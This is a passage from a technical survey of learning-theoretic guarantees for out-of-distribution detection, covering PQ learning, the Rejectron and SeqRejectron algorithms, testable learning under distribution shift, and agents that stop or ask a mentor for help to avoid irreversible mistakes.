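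The same strategy works for any class that meets the two conditions. Every set on the list contains the whole sample, so finite VC dimension keeps false alarms rare. Each outsider is accepted with probability at most η, so the expected miss rate is also at most η. Conversely, suppose a proper learner succeeds, and its examples are drawn uniformly from S. For any x outside the closure of S, some category contains S but not x. The OOD source might always produce x, so the learner must rarely accept it. This holds for every such x, so the learner's random outputs are already spread out as required. A further argument, which uses finite VC dimension, turns these outputs into a list of bounded length.

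The learner needs few random bits, about ten for a list of 1,000 sets, and sometimes the sample can supply them. Suppose the class consists of {1}, {2} and every set {1, 2, i}. A sample with many 1s and many 2s but nothing else leaves i unknown. The learner can use the number of 1s as its choice of i, because this number varies between samples. Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026), in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, prove that for countable sets of inputs, which include all digital ones, a learner without randomness exists exactly when the two conditions hold and the class contains the closure of every single example. For one class on a far larger infinite set of inputs, they prove that the standard axioms of set theory are not enough to prove or disprove that such a learner exists.

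Randomizing the learner's choice protects only against an OOD source that does not depend on that choice. If the learner picks {1, 437}, an adversary who can inspect the detector can send 437 every time, and the detector will accept it. The closure is not vulnerable to this attack because it contains no outsiders.

### Finite VC dimension is not enough even for non-uniform learning

Ben-David and colleagues also let the sample size depend on the category, though not on the source. This kind of non-uniform learning can still fail for a class of VC dimension 1. Each set in their example contains 1, 2 and every second whole number from some starting point on, such as {1, 2, 5, 7, 9, …}. If the ID source produces only 1s and 2s, the category could be either {1, 2, 3, 5, 7, …} or {1, 2, 4, 6, 8, …}.

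1. A proper learner has to output some set in the class. Beyond its starting point, this set contains exactly one of any two consecutive numbers.
2. Choose two consecutive numbers so large that the learner's starting point almost certainly lies below them.
3. If the category is the odd one, let the OOD source always produce the even number of the two. If it is the even one, let the source always produce the odd number.
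4. The examples look the same in both cases, so the learner accepts the outsider with probability close to 1/2 or higher in at least one of them.

The argument uses only two categories, so choosing a separate sample size for each does not help. An unrestricted learner would accept 1 and 2. Even a proper learner can eventually bring its error to zero for any fixed source by moving its starting point upward as the sample grows, but nobody can say in advance when the error will be small.

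### Identification in the limit

E. Mark Gold introduced a more lenient standard in 1967, which Dana Angluin later developed. A learner receives the members of a language one by one, in any order, and guesses which language it is after each one. It identifies the language in the limit if it eventually settles on the right answer and never changes it. The number of examples it needs may depend on the language and the order, and the learner does not have to detect when it has reached its final answer.

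Gold's model also guarantees that every member eventually appears, whereas an ID source may never produce some members. This guarantee makes some hard classes easy to learn. For example, if the category contains every whole number except one, a learner can always guess that the missing number is the smallest one it has not yet seen. It will eventually guess correctly and never change its guess again.

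However, no learner can identify every category if the possibilities also include the one with no number missing. An opponent can hold back one number until the learner names it as missing, then reveal it and hold back another. If the learner eventually names each number held back, it keeps changing its answer forever, even though the opponent eventually reveals every number. If the learner never names one of them, that number may really be missing, and the learner fails to identify the category.

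### What a claim about competence would need

A developer might claim that an agent knows the boundary of its competence because a detector fitted to states the agent handles well accepts only such states. The closure's guarantee applies only if the developer specifies a class of regions that includes the agent's true region of competence. If the agent makes mistakes in a small pocket inside an otherwise sound region, and no region in the class has a hole there, the closure can include the pocket.

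A richer class can include regions with holes, but it may violate the intersection condition. If the class can exclude any one of k states while keeping the rest, the argument about the circle applies, and a learner with fewer than about k/2 examples has error of at least 25% in the worst case. To rule this out for a game, the developer would need a reason why the agent cannot be competent in all but one of a very large set of reachable states.

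The examples must also be true members. A self-play record shows the states the agent visited, including some where it blundered. If the sample contains even one of these, the closure will include a state outside the category, and perhaps nearby states as well. Testing the agent on chosen states would help with both problems, if the test can tell good play from bad. The results could be used to remove false members from the sample, and they would give the learner answers to the kind of question that made half-planes learnable.

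## Proofs for detectors that see the test inputs before deciding

In the impossibility proofs, the learner must fix its accepted region before any test input arrives, so an OOD source can concentrate on whatever the learner wrongly accepts. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) instead let the learner first see a batch of unlabeled test inputs, all of which an adversary may have chosen. The learner may abstain on any input. Wrong answers on test inputs and abstentions on inputs from the training source both count as failures.

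### PQ learning

Let P be the source of the training inputs and Q the source of all test inputs, which may mix familiar and unfamiliar ones. An unknown rule f, from a class C of VC dimension d, gives the correct yes-or-no label in training and testing alike. The learner receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q. It outputs a classifier h and a region S of inputs that it will answer. Two rates measure its performance:

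- rej_P is the probability that an input from P falls outside S, which is the false alarm rate.
- err_Q is the probability that an input from Q falls inside S and h labels it wrongly.

A learner *PQ-learns* C if it runs in polynomial time and some sample size, polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ, guarantees

rej_P + err_Q ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ,

for every P, every Q and every f in C. This is uniform learnability over all pairs of sources, overlapping ones included, which Fang and colleagues proved impossible for OOD detection. PQ learning is possible because err_Q is not a miss rate. An OOD input that the learner answers correctly counts as a success, and the definition sets no limit on abstentions under Q.

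PQ learning can still serve as a kind of detection. Suppose the label marks whether an input belongs to a category, and all the training examples are members. Half-planes were not learnable in this setting because the learner could not distinguish a repeated outsider on a circle from members it had not yet seen. But in a large test batch, the repeated outsider makes up a much larger share of the inputs than any single unseen member. A learner that sees the batch can therefore abstain on the outsider and accept the rest.

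### Rejectron

Goldwasser and colleagues' main algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Fit a rule h from C to the labelled training examples.
2. Search C for a rule c that agrees with h on every training example and disagrees with h on as many test inputs as possible, counting only inputs the learner would still answer.
3. If c and h disagree on at most a share ε of the batch, stop.
4. Otherwise, abstain from now on wherever c and h disagree, and return to step 2.

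In the earlier example, each rule cuts a line at one point and labels everything to the left "yes" and everything to the right "no". The training examples cover 0 to 4, all labeled "yes", and 6 to 10, all labeled "no". The learner puts its cut at 5, but the true cut is at 5.8. An adversary submits a batch of 1,000 inputs, of which 300 are copies of 5.5 and the rest are ordinary. The learner's rule wrongly labels all 300 copies "no".

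With ε = 5%, Rejectron finds that a cut at 5.9 fits the training examples equally well and disagrees with h on 30% of the batch, so it abstains between 5 and 5.9. Rejectron then stops, because no other cut that fits the training data disagrees with h on any remaining test input. It would have abstained on the copies even if the true cut had been at 5.2 and h had been right about them, because a cut at 5.9 would still have fit the training data.

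If the adversary had sent only 40 copies, or 4% of the batch, Rejectron would have stopped at once and answered all 40 wrongly. If the batch had contained an input at 50, far outside the training data, Rejectron would still have answered "no", because every cut that fits the training examples gives that answer.

A simpler idea is to abstain on every test input whose label the training data do not determine. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, point out that this can mean abstaining on all of them even when P and Q are the same. For example, if P is uniform on a circle and all the training examples are members, then for any new point, some half-plane contains every training example but not that point. Rejectron abstains only if a single half-plane of this kind excludes more than a fraction ε of the test batch, which is very unlikely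 when P and Q are the same.

The proof has one part for each kind of failure.

**Errors.** The true rule f agrees with h on every training example, so it is always a candidate in step 2. Therefore, when Rejectron stops, the inputs it has answered wrongly make up at most a share ε of the batch. This bound holds with certainty for every batch.

Rejectron never abstains on a training example. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds, and h and fewer than 1/ε rules determine the abstention region. This limits how many regions are possible. By the usual PAC argument, if a region from this limited collection contains none of the n training examples, it probably contains few other inputs from P.

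Step 2 needs only an ordinary learning program that finds the rule with the fewest errors. The program is run on n + 1 copies of each training input, labeled by h, and one copy of each remaining test input, with the opposite of h's label. A mistake on a single training input then counts as n + 1 errors, more than mistakes on the whole test batch.

### Why the learner must choose its region last

The moves come in this order:

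1. The learner fits h to the training examples.
2. The adversary inspects the training examples, f, h and the learner's code, and then chooses the batch.
3. The learner chooses the region S in which it will answer.

If the learner had to choose S before the adversary moved, the adversary could fill the batch with copies of one input in S that h labels wrongly, and the error rate would be 100%. Better training would prevent this only if it removed every error from S.

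Rejectron uses no randomness, so with the original order the adversary can still work out which region the learner will choose for any batch. This does not help the adversary, because the bound on errors holds for all batches at once. An error repeated too often crosses the threshold at which Rejectron abstains.

The guarantee covers the current test batch and, with somewhat worse constants, future inputs from the same Q. It does not cover an adversary who studies the region S and then changes Q. Against such an adversary, the learner would have to compute a new region for each new batch.

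### URejectron

A second algorithm, URejectron, finds its region without labels. It looks for two rules in C that agree on all the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs, instead of one rule that disagrees with h. It abstains wherever the two rules disagree, then repeats the search. One can then combine the region with a separately trained classifier, including a multiclass one. Its bounds for a batch are the same as Rejectron's.

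Because URejectron ignores the labels, it sometimes abstains unnecessarily. Suppose the training data on the line also had a gap between 7 and 8, with "no" examples on both sides. Rejectron would answer "no" to any number of test inputs at 7.5. URejectron would abstain if enough test inputs fell there, because cuts at 7.1 and 7.9 agree on every training input but disagree at 7.5. URejectron also has to search over pairs of rules, which is a harder computation.

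### How many examples it takes

A smaller ε allows more rounds, so the abstention region can be more complicated and may exclude more inputs drawn from P. For a batch of n inputs, the bound on errors is ε and the bound on abstentions is about 2d·log₂(2n)/(εn). These bounds are equal when ε is about √(2d·log₂(2n)/n).

Apart from constants and logarithms, this is √(d/n), whereas the error without any shift is of order d/n. With d = 10 and n = 100,000, these are about 1% and 0.01%. With the constants and logarithms included, the formula gives 5.9% both for errors on the batch and for abstentions on ordinary inputs. For future inputs from Q, Goldwasser and colleagues' bounds, with 95% confidence, are about 20% for errors and 10% for abstentions.

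They also prove that no learner can improve on √(d/n) by more than constants and logarithms for every class. In their construction, P is uniform over the numbers from 1 to 8n, and Q is uniform over the first √(8dn) of them. The true rule says "yes" to d unknown numbers in that smaller range and "no" to everything else. With d = 10 and n = 100,000, P covers 800,000 numbers and Q only 2,828. The training sample misses about 2,500 of those 2,828, including, on average, about nine of the ten with the label "yes". The learner has two sensible choices for the numbers it has not seen:

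- Abstaining on all of them gives a false alarm rate of about 2,500/800,000, or 0.3%.
- Answering "no" to all of them gives an error rate of about 9/2,828, which is also 0.3%.

Mixing the two choices does not help much. More test inputs don't help much either, because the learner would face the same choice even if it knew Q exactly. A further construction shows that having too few test inputs can also limit the learner, so in the worst case it needs on the order of d/ε² inputs of each kind, training and test.

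### When no rule is perfect

The guarantee assumes that C contains a rule with no errors. Goldwasser and colleagues also study an agnostic version, in which some rule in C has an error rate of at most η on both training and test data, and the learner knows η. They prove that the sum of errors and abstentions can then be at least √(η/8), even for a class of VC dimension 1 and no matter how large the samples are.

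For η = 2%, their construction uses eleven inputs. In training, each of the first ten has probability 1%, the eleventh has probability 90%, and all the labels are "no". In testing, each of the first ten has probability 10%, and one of them, chosen at random, is labeled "yes". The rule that labels only that input "yes" has an error rate of 1% in training and zero in testing, but the learner cannot tell which input that is. If it abstains on all ten, its false alarm rate is 10%, and if it answers "no" to all ten, its test error rate is 10%.

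An agnostic version of Rejectron comes within a constant factor of this limit, but the constants are large. At η = 2%, even with unlimited data, its guarantee allows errors on 44% of test inputs and abstentions on 80% of inputs from P. Lowering these figures to about 3% and 6% would require an η of about 0.01%. Image classification and game-playing tasks rarely have a known rule that accurate, so the theorem guarantees little for them.

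### How often the learner abstains on test inputs

PQ learning limits abstentions under P, but a user will also want to know how often the learner abstains on the test inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues show that

rej_Q ≤ rej_P + TV(P, Q),

where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any one set of inputs. It is 0 for identical sources and 1 for sources with disjoint supports. In the disjoint case the bound is at least 1 and so says nothing. A learner may abstain on every test input and still meet the definition.

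The bound can also be far too pessimistic. In one of the paper's examples, a program learns to judge whether mushrooms are edible, using training data with 100 equally common species. The test data contain nine of these species and one new one, all equally common. The total variation distance is 0.91, but a learner that answers for all familiar species abstains on only 10% of the test inputs. More generally, abstentions on inputs that Q produces at most Λ times as often as P does make up at most Λ·rej_P of the test inputs.

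Abstaining on every input outside the training support may be exactly what we want from a detector. But an adversary who can supply new inputs may then be able to stop the system from answering at all.

### Experiments with handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tested the idea on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. The training data were 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters. They built two test batches of 48,000 images each, and half of each batch was ordinary lower-case letters. The other half of the first batch was the same letters in upper case. For the other half of the second batch, they found one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 near-copies of it, each with a single pixel changed by at most 4 of 256 brightness levels.

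They compared a simple form of URejectron with SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to abstain from training data alone. SelectiveNet's results were:

| Inputs | Abstentions | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lower-case letters | 21.08% | 0.02% |
| Batch with upper-case letters | 45.89% | 0.81% |
| Batch with repeated errors | 24.04% | 76.78% |

The last error rate probably refers to the near-copies alone, because they could be at most 66% of the images SelectiveNet answered in the whole batch. Either way, SelectiveNet handled the upper-case letters well without seeing the batch but failed badly on the repeated errors.

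The simple URejectron trained a classifier to tell training images from test images and abstained on those that looked most like test images. Goldwasser and colleagues plot its results at every threshold, and at a suitable one it rarely abstained on ordinary letters and made few errors on the images it labeled, for both batches. This is an easy test because thousands of nearly identical images are simple to pick out. The simple version also runs for only one round and lacks the full algorithm's guarantee.

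### Charging for each abstention

Kalai and Kanade avoid the √(d/n) rate by changing the loss. A wrong answer adds 1 to the loss, abstaining on a test input adds a fixed smaller amount α, and abstaining on hypothetical inputs from P adds nothing. Their algorithm chooses a probability of abstaining on each test input to minimise the highest total loss possible under any rule consistent with the training examples, a calculation that involves no unknown quantities.

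Suppose an adversary replaces some inputs in an ordinary batch. A learner who knew which ones could abstain on exactly those and answer the rest, where ordinary PAC theory applies. Since the algorithm minimises the worst-case cost, its own worst case is no higher than that of this better-informed learner. Kalai and Kanade's bound on the average cost per input is therefore

α × (share of inputs replaced) + (2d·log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ))/n.

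With d = 10 and n = 100,000, the second term is about 0.4%, compared with Rejectron's 5.9%. If α = 0.1 and the adversary replaces 10% of the batch, the total is at most about 1.4%. If the adversary replaces the whole batch, the bound is slightly above α, and the learner could achieve α by abstaining on everything.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

All these algorithms rely on a subroutine that finds the rule with the fewest errors, and for many simple classes that problem is NP-hard. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, ask for less so that they can compute it quickly. Their learner either rejects the whole test batch or accepts it and outputs a classifier. It must meet two conditions, each with high probability:

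- **Soundness.** If it accepts, the classifier's error under the test source is at most ε.
- **Completeness.** If the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it accepts.

They assume that the training inputs follow a standard distribution such as a Gaussian. One of their methods computes the test batch's low-degree moments, which are averages of products of coordinates, and rejects the batch if any moment differs noticeably from its known training value. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training labels and uses its sign as the classifier. The squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the moments match, two polynomials that are close on the training data are therefore also close on the test batch. The method works for classes whose rules lie between two low-degree polynomials that are close together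 on average, including half-spaces, decision trees and several others.

Testable learning of some classes requires exponentially many inputs. A rule that labels strings of d plus and minus signs "yes" or "no" is monotone if changing a minus to a plus never turns a "yes" into a "no". Klivans and colleagues prove that, for error and failure probability of at most 10% and large enough d, testable learning of monotone rules requires 2^(0.04d) training inputs or that many test inputs. At d = 1,000, this is about a trillion inputs. Ordinary learning of the same rules, with uniformly distributed inputs, takes time that grows roughly as 2^√d. They prove the same lower bound for convex sets under a Gaussian distribution.

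The following sketch shows why a test batch may not help here. Suppose the test inputs are drawn uniformly from a random set of bit strings that is exponentially large but still a tiny fraction of all strings. A much smaller sample will almost never contain a repeat, so it looks like a sample from the uniform distribution over all strings, which the learner has to accept. In almost every pair of random strings, each string has a 1 somewhere the other has a 0, so a monotone rule can assign nearly arbitrary labels to the strings in the set. The training examples almost certainly include none of these strings. The learner therefore accepts a batch whose labels it cannot predict.

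### Tolerating small shifts

Completeness guarantees that the learner will accept a batch only if the distribution hasn't changed, and moment tests can reject a batch because of a negligible shift. Suppose readings have mean 0 and variance 1, and one in a million is replaced by the value 10,000. This changes any classifier's error rate by at most one in a million, but it raises the average squared reading from 1 to about 101.

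In *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024) remove such outliers instead of rejecting the batch. They require only that no low-degree polynomial has a much larger average square on the test inputs than on the training distribution. If one does, they discard the test inputs where its square is very large, nearly all of which they prove are outliers, and repeat. For the readings, the polynomial x has too large an average square, and discarding the extreme values fixes this.

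This method lets a learner accept batches whose total variation distance from the training distribution is of order ε. It also gives the first PQ learners whose running time is not exponential in a power of the dimension. For half-spaces with Gaussian training inputs and a perfect rule, the running time is d^(O(log 1/ε)), which is polynomial in d for any fixed ε. These results depend on knowing that the training inputs are Gaussian or similarly well behaved, which photographs and game positions are not.

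### Drift and contamination can look the same

Deployed detectors often adjust to the unlabelled inputs they receive, because in-distribution (ID) inputs change over time, for example when a camera ages or customers start writing about new subjects. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) proves a limit on such adjustments by comparing two scenarios. In both, the designer knows the original distribution of ID scores and wants a false alarm rate of at most α.

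- **Drift.** Every input is ID, but high scores have become more common.
- **Contamination.** The ID scores have not changed, but a share π of the inputs is OOD. Their scores are distributed exactly like the top share α of the original ID scores.

One can choose the drift so that the overall distribution of scores is the same in both worlds. A detector without labels must then behave identically in both.

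Take 1,000 inputs with α = 10% and π = 5%. Under contamination, 50 inputs are OOD and all of them score above the original threshold, along with about 95 of the 950 ID inputs. That makes 145 high scores. Under drift, all 145 would be ID, and the detector could flag at most 100 inputs. Since ID and OOD inputs are distributed identically within the high range, flagging the 100 highest catches only 100/145 of the OOD inputs, or 69%. In general, the share it can catch is at most

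α / (π + α(1 − π)).

For α = 10%, the limit is 91.7% when 1% of inputs are OOD, 69.0% when 5% are, and 52.6% when 10% are. A detector with labels could catch every OOD input in the contaminated world while keeping its false alarm rate at 10%. The limit is a worst case, and OOD inputs with scores far above the ID range are easier to catch.

PQ learning does not contradict this theorem, because it counts false alarms only under the original source P. A PQ learner may therefore abstain without penalty on inputs that have become common through harmless drift, whereas Balachandran's detector has to keep accepting them.

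Seeing test inputs can make a detector worse. Some detectors store the test inputs that look most unfamiliar and compare later inputs with them. During a long run of ID inputs, such a detector stores some of them by mistake, which makes similar ID inputs look unfamiliar and leads to more mistakes. In Balachandran's experiments, when at most 10% of inputs were OOD and they arrived in bursts, over 90% of the stored inputs were ID. The AUROC fell by 0.163 on average. He proves that comparing candidates only with a fixed reserve of ID inputs prevents this feedback, even if an adversary chooses the OOD inputs.

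### From a batch to a game

A batch guarantee could help the developer of a game-playing agent review games that have already been played. Suppose an opponent finds one winning line of play and repeats it in 30% of 10,000 games. Positions from that line would appear often enough in the record for Rejectron to flag them, provided some rule that fits the training data classified them differently. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest similar uses, such as checking a day's images in the evening or recognising a new disease in a group of past lung scans.

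Rejectron's guarantee is much weaker than a guarantee of noticing every unfamiliar state on arrival. Rejectron sees the whole batch before deciding, but a game-playing agent has to move before it has seen the rest. A later algorithm, SeqRejectron, adapts the method to inputs that arrive one at a time. Rejectron also tolerates errors on a share ε of the batch. If ε is 5.9%, that allows 5,900 errors in 100,000 positions, and one blunder can lose a game. An adversary who knows ε can repeat an error until just before the algorithm would react.

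The number of examples is another obstacle. For a class of rules with VC dimension one million, a bound of 5% would require about 29 billion labelled positions and a test batch of the same size. The class would also have to contain a rule that judges every position correctly. Otherwise, all the rules that fit the training data may agree on a wrong answer in an unfamiliar position, and Rejectron will not abstain there, even if the opponent returns to it repeatedly.

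## Proofs for agents that can stop or ask for help during a task

SeqRejectron, the sequential version of Rejectron, is for agents whose actions affect what they see next. Suppose an agent imitates an expert and has a 1% chance of an error at each step in states the expert would visit. If errors are independent, the agent makes at least one error in 87% of 200-step runs. That error may put it in a state the expert never visits, where it has no examples to imitate.

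Until the agent first departs from the expert, it takes the same actions as the expert and reaches each state with the same probability. To be safe, it only has to stop before that first departure. Examples of the expert's behaviour can show whether a stopping rule would halt the agent in time.

### One expert in two environments

Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, consider a training environment and a test environment with the same states, actions and costs. They differ in their dynamics, meaning the probabilities of starting in each state and of moving from one state to another after each action. These differences can be arbitrary. The same expert acts in both environments, and the learner receives two sets of records:

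- labelled runs from the training environment, which show the states and the expert's actions;
- unlabelled runs from the test environment, which show only the states.

For example, sensors on a fleet of cars record how good drivers steer in one city. Dashcam videos from another city show where good drivers went, but not how they steered.

The learner outputs a policy, which chooses an action in each state, and a rule for when to stop. For a tolerance ε, it must meet two conditions:

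- **Completeness.** In the training environment, it stops before the end of a run with probability at most ε.
- **Soundness.** In the test environment, its expected cost before stopping exceeds the expert's, under the same stopping rule, by at most ε.

As in PQ learning, neither condition limits how often the agent stops in the test environment. If the expert visits entirely different states there than in training, the agent may have to stop immediately.

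### Validator policies

Suppose first that the expert's policy is deterministic and belongs to a known finite class, Π. The learner keeps every policy in Π that matches the expert's actions in all the labelled runs. It picks one of these as its base policy and a few others as validators. The agent follows the base policy and stops at the first state where any validator would act differently.

For instance, if all the training roads were dry, some of the remaining policies brake on ice and others do not. If the base policy would keep driving on an icy road, a validator that brakes makes the agent stop.

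If the expert's own policy were among the validators, the agent would always stop in time. The learner can't tell which policy that is, and using all the remaining policies as validators could make the agent stop far too often. It therefore needs a small set that, on nearly every test run, stops the agent no later than the expert's policy would. Goel and colleagues prove that such sets exist:

1. Fix a test run. Each remaining policy has a first step at which it disagrees with the base policy, or never disagrees.
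2. Draw K validators and one further policy, the challenger, independently from the same distribution over the remaining policies. These K + 1 draws are exchangeable, so each is equally likely to be the one that disagrees strictly before all the others. For the challenger, this probability is at most 1/(K + 1).
3. On average, the validators therefore stop later than the challenger on at most a share 1/(K + 1) of the test runs.
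4. This argument draws the validators from the challenger's distribution, which the learner does not know. But we can treat the choice as a game between a player who picks the challenger and a player who picks the validators. By the minimax theorem, if the second player can keep late stops to 1/(K + 1) against every known distribution, one random way of picking validators does so against every challenger. The expert's policy is one of the possible challengers.

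About 1/ρ validators are enough to keep late stops to a share ρ of the test runs (for example, about 20 validators for a 5% share). This number does not depend on the length of a run, the number of states or the size of Π.

SeqRejectron finds a suitable way of picking validators by simulating repeated rounds of this game on the unlabelled runs. It then draws several sets of validators (seven for 95% confidence) and combines them, in case one is poor. Because there are few validators and they never disagree with the base policy on a labelled run, the usual PAC argument shows that they will rarely stop the agent on new runs in the training environment.

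### How many runs it takes

A simpler method runs Rejectron separately at each step. To keep the total error over H steps below ε, each step needs a tolerance of about ε/H, and the sample size grows with the inverse square of the tolerance. If C is the largest possible total cost of a run, the two methods need about

- H²C²·log|Π|/ε² runs for the per-step method;
- C²·log|Π|/ε² runs for SeqRejectron.

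With log|Π| = 100, ε = 0.05, H = 200 and C = 1, these are 1.6 billion and 40,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. But the constants are large. For 95% confidence, SeqRejectron's theorem requires about 3 million labelled and 13 million unlabelled runs in this example.

SeqRejectron avoids the factor H² because it counts failures per run. A run fails if the agent departs from the expert before stopping, and the penalty for a failure is at most C, whatever happens afterwards. The improvement is largest when C stays small in long runs, as in a game where only losing is penalized. It also depends on using the same network at every step, because log|Π| grows in proportion to H when each step has a separate rule.

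Goel and colleagues also bound how often the agent stops in the test environment. As in PQ learning, the bound includes a total variation distance, here between the distributions of the expert's state sequences in the two environments.

Stopping halfway may be dangerous, for example in a moving car, so the analysis also covers an agent that hands over to the expert. If the agent hands over before departing from the expert's behavior, the expert takes over in a state it would have reached anyway, so the deterministic proof also bounds the extra cost of the whole run, including the part after the handover.

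### Experts who act at random

If the expert sometimes acts at random, two policies can differ slightly at every step without ever clearly disagreeing. In this case, SeqRejectron adds up the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of difference, over the steps and stops when the total for any validator passes a threshold. For action probabilities p and q, this distance is 1 − Σ√(p(a)q(a)). If one policy turns left with probability 50% and the other with probability 60%, and both otherwise turn right, the distance is about 0.005, so 200 such steps add up to about 1.

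Learning from such experts takes more data. Goel and colleagues prove that the number of labelled examples must grow at least as fast as 1/ε³, even for tasks with a single step, if the learner's policy has to belong to Π:

1. Choose d states that together have a probability of 2ε in training but make up all of the test inputs. In each, the expert takes the better of two actions with probability 1/2 + 4ε, and the learner does not know which action is better.
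2. The learner can stop in at most half of these states, because stopping in more would break the completeness condition.
3. In the others, guessing the better action costs on average 4ε more than following the expert. Over all d states, the extra cost is at least 2ε, which breaks the soundness condition.
4. Finding the better action in one state takes on the order of 1/ε² observations of it, and each state appears in only a share 2ε/d of training examples. The learner therefore needs on the order of d/ε³ examples.

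The proven lower bound is d/(4096ε³), which is only 195 examples for d = 100 and ε = 0.05, so it is mainly useful for showing how the requirement grows with d and 1/ε. The paper's algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε⁵ labelled runs in general, and the gap between 1/ε³ and 1/ε⁵ remains open. For experts who do not act at random, an earlier lower bound for PQ learning shows that SeqRejectron's 1/ε² rate is the best possible.

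### When no policy matches the expert

The guarantee also weakens if no policy in the class matches the expert exactly. Let Δ be the probability that the best policy in the class departs from the expert at least once in a run, measured in the environment where this is more likely. A version of SeqRejectron adapted to this case has bounds on stopping and on extra cost of order √Δ, even with unlimited data. If departures are independent, a policy that matches the expert on 99.9% of moves departs from it in about 18% of 200-move games, so √Δ is about 0.43.

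Goel and colleagues tried a simplified version on a simulated lunar lander, with training runs in still air and test runs in wind. They used 30 runs of each kind and three validators, and with a suitable threshold, handovers were rare in still air and common in wind. They chose the validators by a heuristic that the theorem does not cover.

### Learners that know what they know

An agent that can ask for the right answer does not need unlabelled runs from the test environment. Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh studied such learners in 2008 under the name "knows what it knows" learning. Inputs arrive one at a time, in an order an adversary may choose. For each input, the learner must either give an answer or say it does not know, in which case it sees the right answer. With high probability, every answer it gives must be accurate, and the number of times it says it does not know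 must stay within a limit known in advance.

If a finite class of rules contains the correct one, the learner can answer whenever all the rules that fit its observations agree, and ask for help otherwise. Each question eliminates at least one rule, so the learner asks at most |H| − 1 questions for a class of |H| rules.

The learner may need nearly that many questions even for intervals on a line. In the earlier example of readings with an unknown upper limit, 300 random examples were enough. But if an adversary sends the readings 1, 2, 3 and so on, all of them normal, each new reading could be the first one above the limit, so the learner has to ask every time. With a million possible readings, it may have to ask about a million questions.

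A learner that is allowed to make mistakes does much better. If it always gives the answer that most of the remaining limits imply, each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so it makes at most about 20 mistakes. But if readings can be any real number, the adversary can always send the midpoint of the range where the limit may lie and declare the learner's answer wrong. Some limit always fits the answers the adversary has declared correct, so the adversary can do this forever.

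The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner. It is infinite for these intervals, although their VC dimension is 1.

### Asking for help when mistakes can be fatal

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can make irreparable mistakes. In each round the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it the right action. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, but the agent never observes this probability. The product of these probabilities across all T rounds is the agent's chance of survival. The goal is for the agent to survive nearly as often as the mentor would, while the share of rounds in which it asks for help falls towards zero as T grows.

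They assume *local generalization*, meaning that if the agent responds to input x with the mentor's action for a different input x′, instead of the mentor's action for x, the probability of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between x and x′. The mentor's advice for one input is therefore nearly as good for a very similar one.

Even with this assumption, if the share of inputs on which an agent asks for help falls to zero, the agent is almost certain to suffer a catastrophe in the worst case, although the mentor never does. In the proof, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is always safe, and advice about one section doesn't help the agent choose in the others. The other action is slightly risky, and the risk is highest in the middle of the section.

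Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, and L = 1. The agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and so makes about 450,000 mistakes. Each mistake carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so the agent's chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

This construction needs mentor policies of unlimited complexity. Plaut and colleagues prove that both the share of questions and the extra risk of catastrophe can vanish if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that meets one of two conditions:

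- The class has finite Littlestone dimension. Inputs can then be fully adversarial.
- The class has finite VC dimension, and the adversary chooses only a distribution for each input, which cannot be too concentrated in any small region.

Their agent uses a standard online learning algorithm to pick a policy from the class, and it updates its choice by asking occasional random questions. Before acting, the agent also finds the nearest input for which the mentor has already answered with the action it is about to take. If that input is too far away, the agent asks the mentor. The online algorithm limits the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the risk of each one. As T grows, the agent lowers the distance threshold, and the risk per mistake falls faster than the number of mistakes rises.

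Intervals on a line meet neither condition when the inputs are adversarial, but Plaut and colleagues give another algorithm that handles this case. It divides the line into short pieces, asks for help once in each, and splits any piece it uses often. For a million inputs between 0 and 1, with L = 1, it asks for help at most about 158,000 times and adds at most 0.6 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. The adversary can still force mistakes by sending midpoints, but these inputs get closer together, so each mistake matters less.

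Without local generalization, the agent can fail on intervals even when inputs are random. Suppose the mentor acts differently in just one of 10,000 sections, and any departure from the mentor is fatal. An agent that can ask 1,000 questions has at least a 90% chance of missing that section. About 100 of a million inputs fall in it, and if the agent misses the section, it will almost certainly get at least one of them wrong.

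### Actions that cannot be undone

That model judges the agent and the mentor on the same inputs, so it compares an agent that has got itself into a bad position with a mentor in the same position. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the agent's whole run with a separate run by the mentor from the same starting point. In one of its examples, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that takes the wrong action loses reward at every later step, and this comparison counts all of that loss.

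Local generalization now applies to the dynamics, so borrowing the mentor's action from a similar state may change the next state's probabilities only slightly. If these changes add up to at most R over a run, the agent's distribution over states never differs from the mentor's by more than R. With rewards between 0 and 1, the agent therefore loses at most R per step. R falls to zero as runs get longer, so the average loss per step does too, even without resets and with infinitely many states.

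The number of questions the agent asks grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Ignoring constants, the task must run for 100 million steps in one dimension, or 10^44 in ten, before the number of questions falls to 1% of the number of steps.

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that computing the distances exactly is like having a perfect OOD detector. Their theorem therefore shows what an agent could achieve with such a detector, but not that it could learn one.

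### The opponent as part of the environment

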